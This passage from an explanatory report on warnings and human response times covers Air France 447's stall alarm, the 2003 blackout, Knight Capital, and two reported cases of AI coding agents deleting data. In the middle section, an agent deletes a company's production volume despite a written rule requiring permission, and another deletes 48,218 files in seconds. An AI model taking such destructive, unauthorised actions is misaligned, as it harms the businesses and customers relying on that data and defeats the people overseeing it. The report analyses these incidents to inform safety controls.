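| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the copilot keeps raising the nose |
| About 2:11:45 | The warning stops after 54 seconds, just after the captain returns from a rest break |
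| About 2:12:17 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The warning stopped because the aircraft's computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there is no stall warning. The aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning even though it was the wrong action.

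This is a serious design flaw, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without any of the pilots mentioning it. The BEA says it was "doubtless already too late" to regain control by the time the captain returned, though elsewhere its report allows that an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered after 2:12. The best chance of recovery came during the first minute, when the warning worked as designed and the crew was expected to respond within seconds.

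The recordings do not show whether the copilots failed to notice the warning or heard it but did not believe it. Another alarm was sounding, and they were already struggling to control the aircraft. They also had reasons to doubt that the aircraft was stalling. The first two warnings had been very short. The copilot flying may have taken the shaking of the stalled aircraft as a sign of flying too fast, as described in some training material. At times, the display that guides the pilot's steering showed commands to raise the nose. No visual signal specifically confirmed the stall, and the copilots had practised responding to stall warnings only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected one.

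The stall warning did not prevent the accident, although the angle of attack was above the warning threshold every time the warning sounded on this flight (a positive predictive value of 100%). BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and suggested that keeping the stall warning working when speed readings fail might help.

### Deletions in seconds

The pilots of flight 447 had about a minute to respond to the warning. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix it.

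Nobody could realistically have stopped the deletion after it began. Drivers on the Gothenburg test track needed 4 to 5 seconds to switch off the automation after a request they had been told to expect. At that speed, Crane would have had about 4 seconds left to notice and understand the deletion without an alert. Even then, pressing stop might not have helped, because a single command can delete a volume, and stopping the agent does not cancel a command it has already sent.

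The other deletion lasted longer. According to TechRadar, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 468 files a second. The table applies some response times from earlier sections to this rate, though none of them come from people supervising coding agents.

| Agent stopped after | Basis | Files already deleted |
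|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Test-track drivers switching off automation | 2,300 |
| 11 s | Hospital staff confirming high-severity alarms | 5,100 |
| 72 s | Nurses responding to alarms about lethal heart rhythms | 33,700 |
| Up to 30 min after the session | OpenAI's review of its coding agents | 48,218 |

A person could have saved some of the files, but only with an immediate alert and a quick way to stop the agent. Even the fastest response in the table would have come after 2,300 deletions. Preventing every deletion would have required a control that acted before the first one, such as a permission setting the agent could not override.

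PocketOS had only a written rule that the agent must not take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. When Crane asked why, it listed the rules it had broken and said that it should have asked first. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't describe what led to the action.

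Crane initially said that three months of reservations were gone. The company had a 30-hour outage and recovered its data two days later, so a copy must have survived somewhere. Customers could not access their bookings in the meantime. The 48,218 files would likewise have been recoverable only if copies existed outside the agent's reach.

Despite their precise figures, both accounts are much weaker evidence than the official reports because neither is independent. Crane owns the affected company, and the developer's account comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists.

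### Hindsight and missing successes

All these cases became known because something went badly wrong. If warnings prevented 999 of every 1,000 possible accidents, accident reports would cover only the one they failed to prevent. Such reports can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens.

The Air France investigation partly avoids this problem because BEA also studied earlier flights on which the speed readings had failed. The crews on those flights had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, but they did not lose control of the aircraft, so ignoring a brief stall warning cannot by itself explain the crash. The comparison is less useful for the continuous warning, which lasted far longer. BEA also found that crews reported some incidents so vaguely that only a later analysis of flight data revealed the safety problems. Even a near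 miss may therefore leave little evidence of how the warning affected the crew.

Investigators also know which signals turned out to matter. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. The timeline of the blackout lists one clue after another and almost nothing else. At the time, FirstEnergy's problems were among several hundred possible violations of the grid's operating limits shown by the regional coordinator's software.

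Which link an investigation identifies as having failed depends partly on the investigator. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It blames the decisions of people and organisations, including those who should have kept trees away from the lines. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, so it looked for missing controls. BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. They can all be right, because any one of several changes may be enough to prevent an accident. FirstEnergy might have avoided the blackout by trimming its trees, and its operators might have acted in time if IT staff had called them.

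A repair made after one accident can also be too narrow to prevent the next. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not considered whether it could stop wrong orders whichever system sent them.
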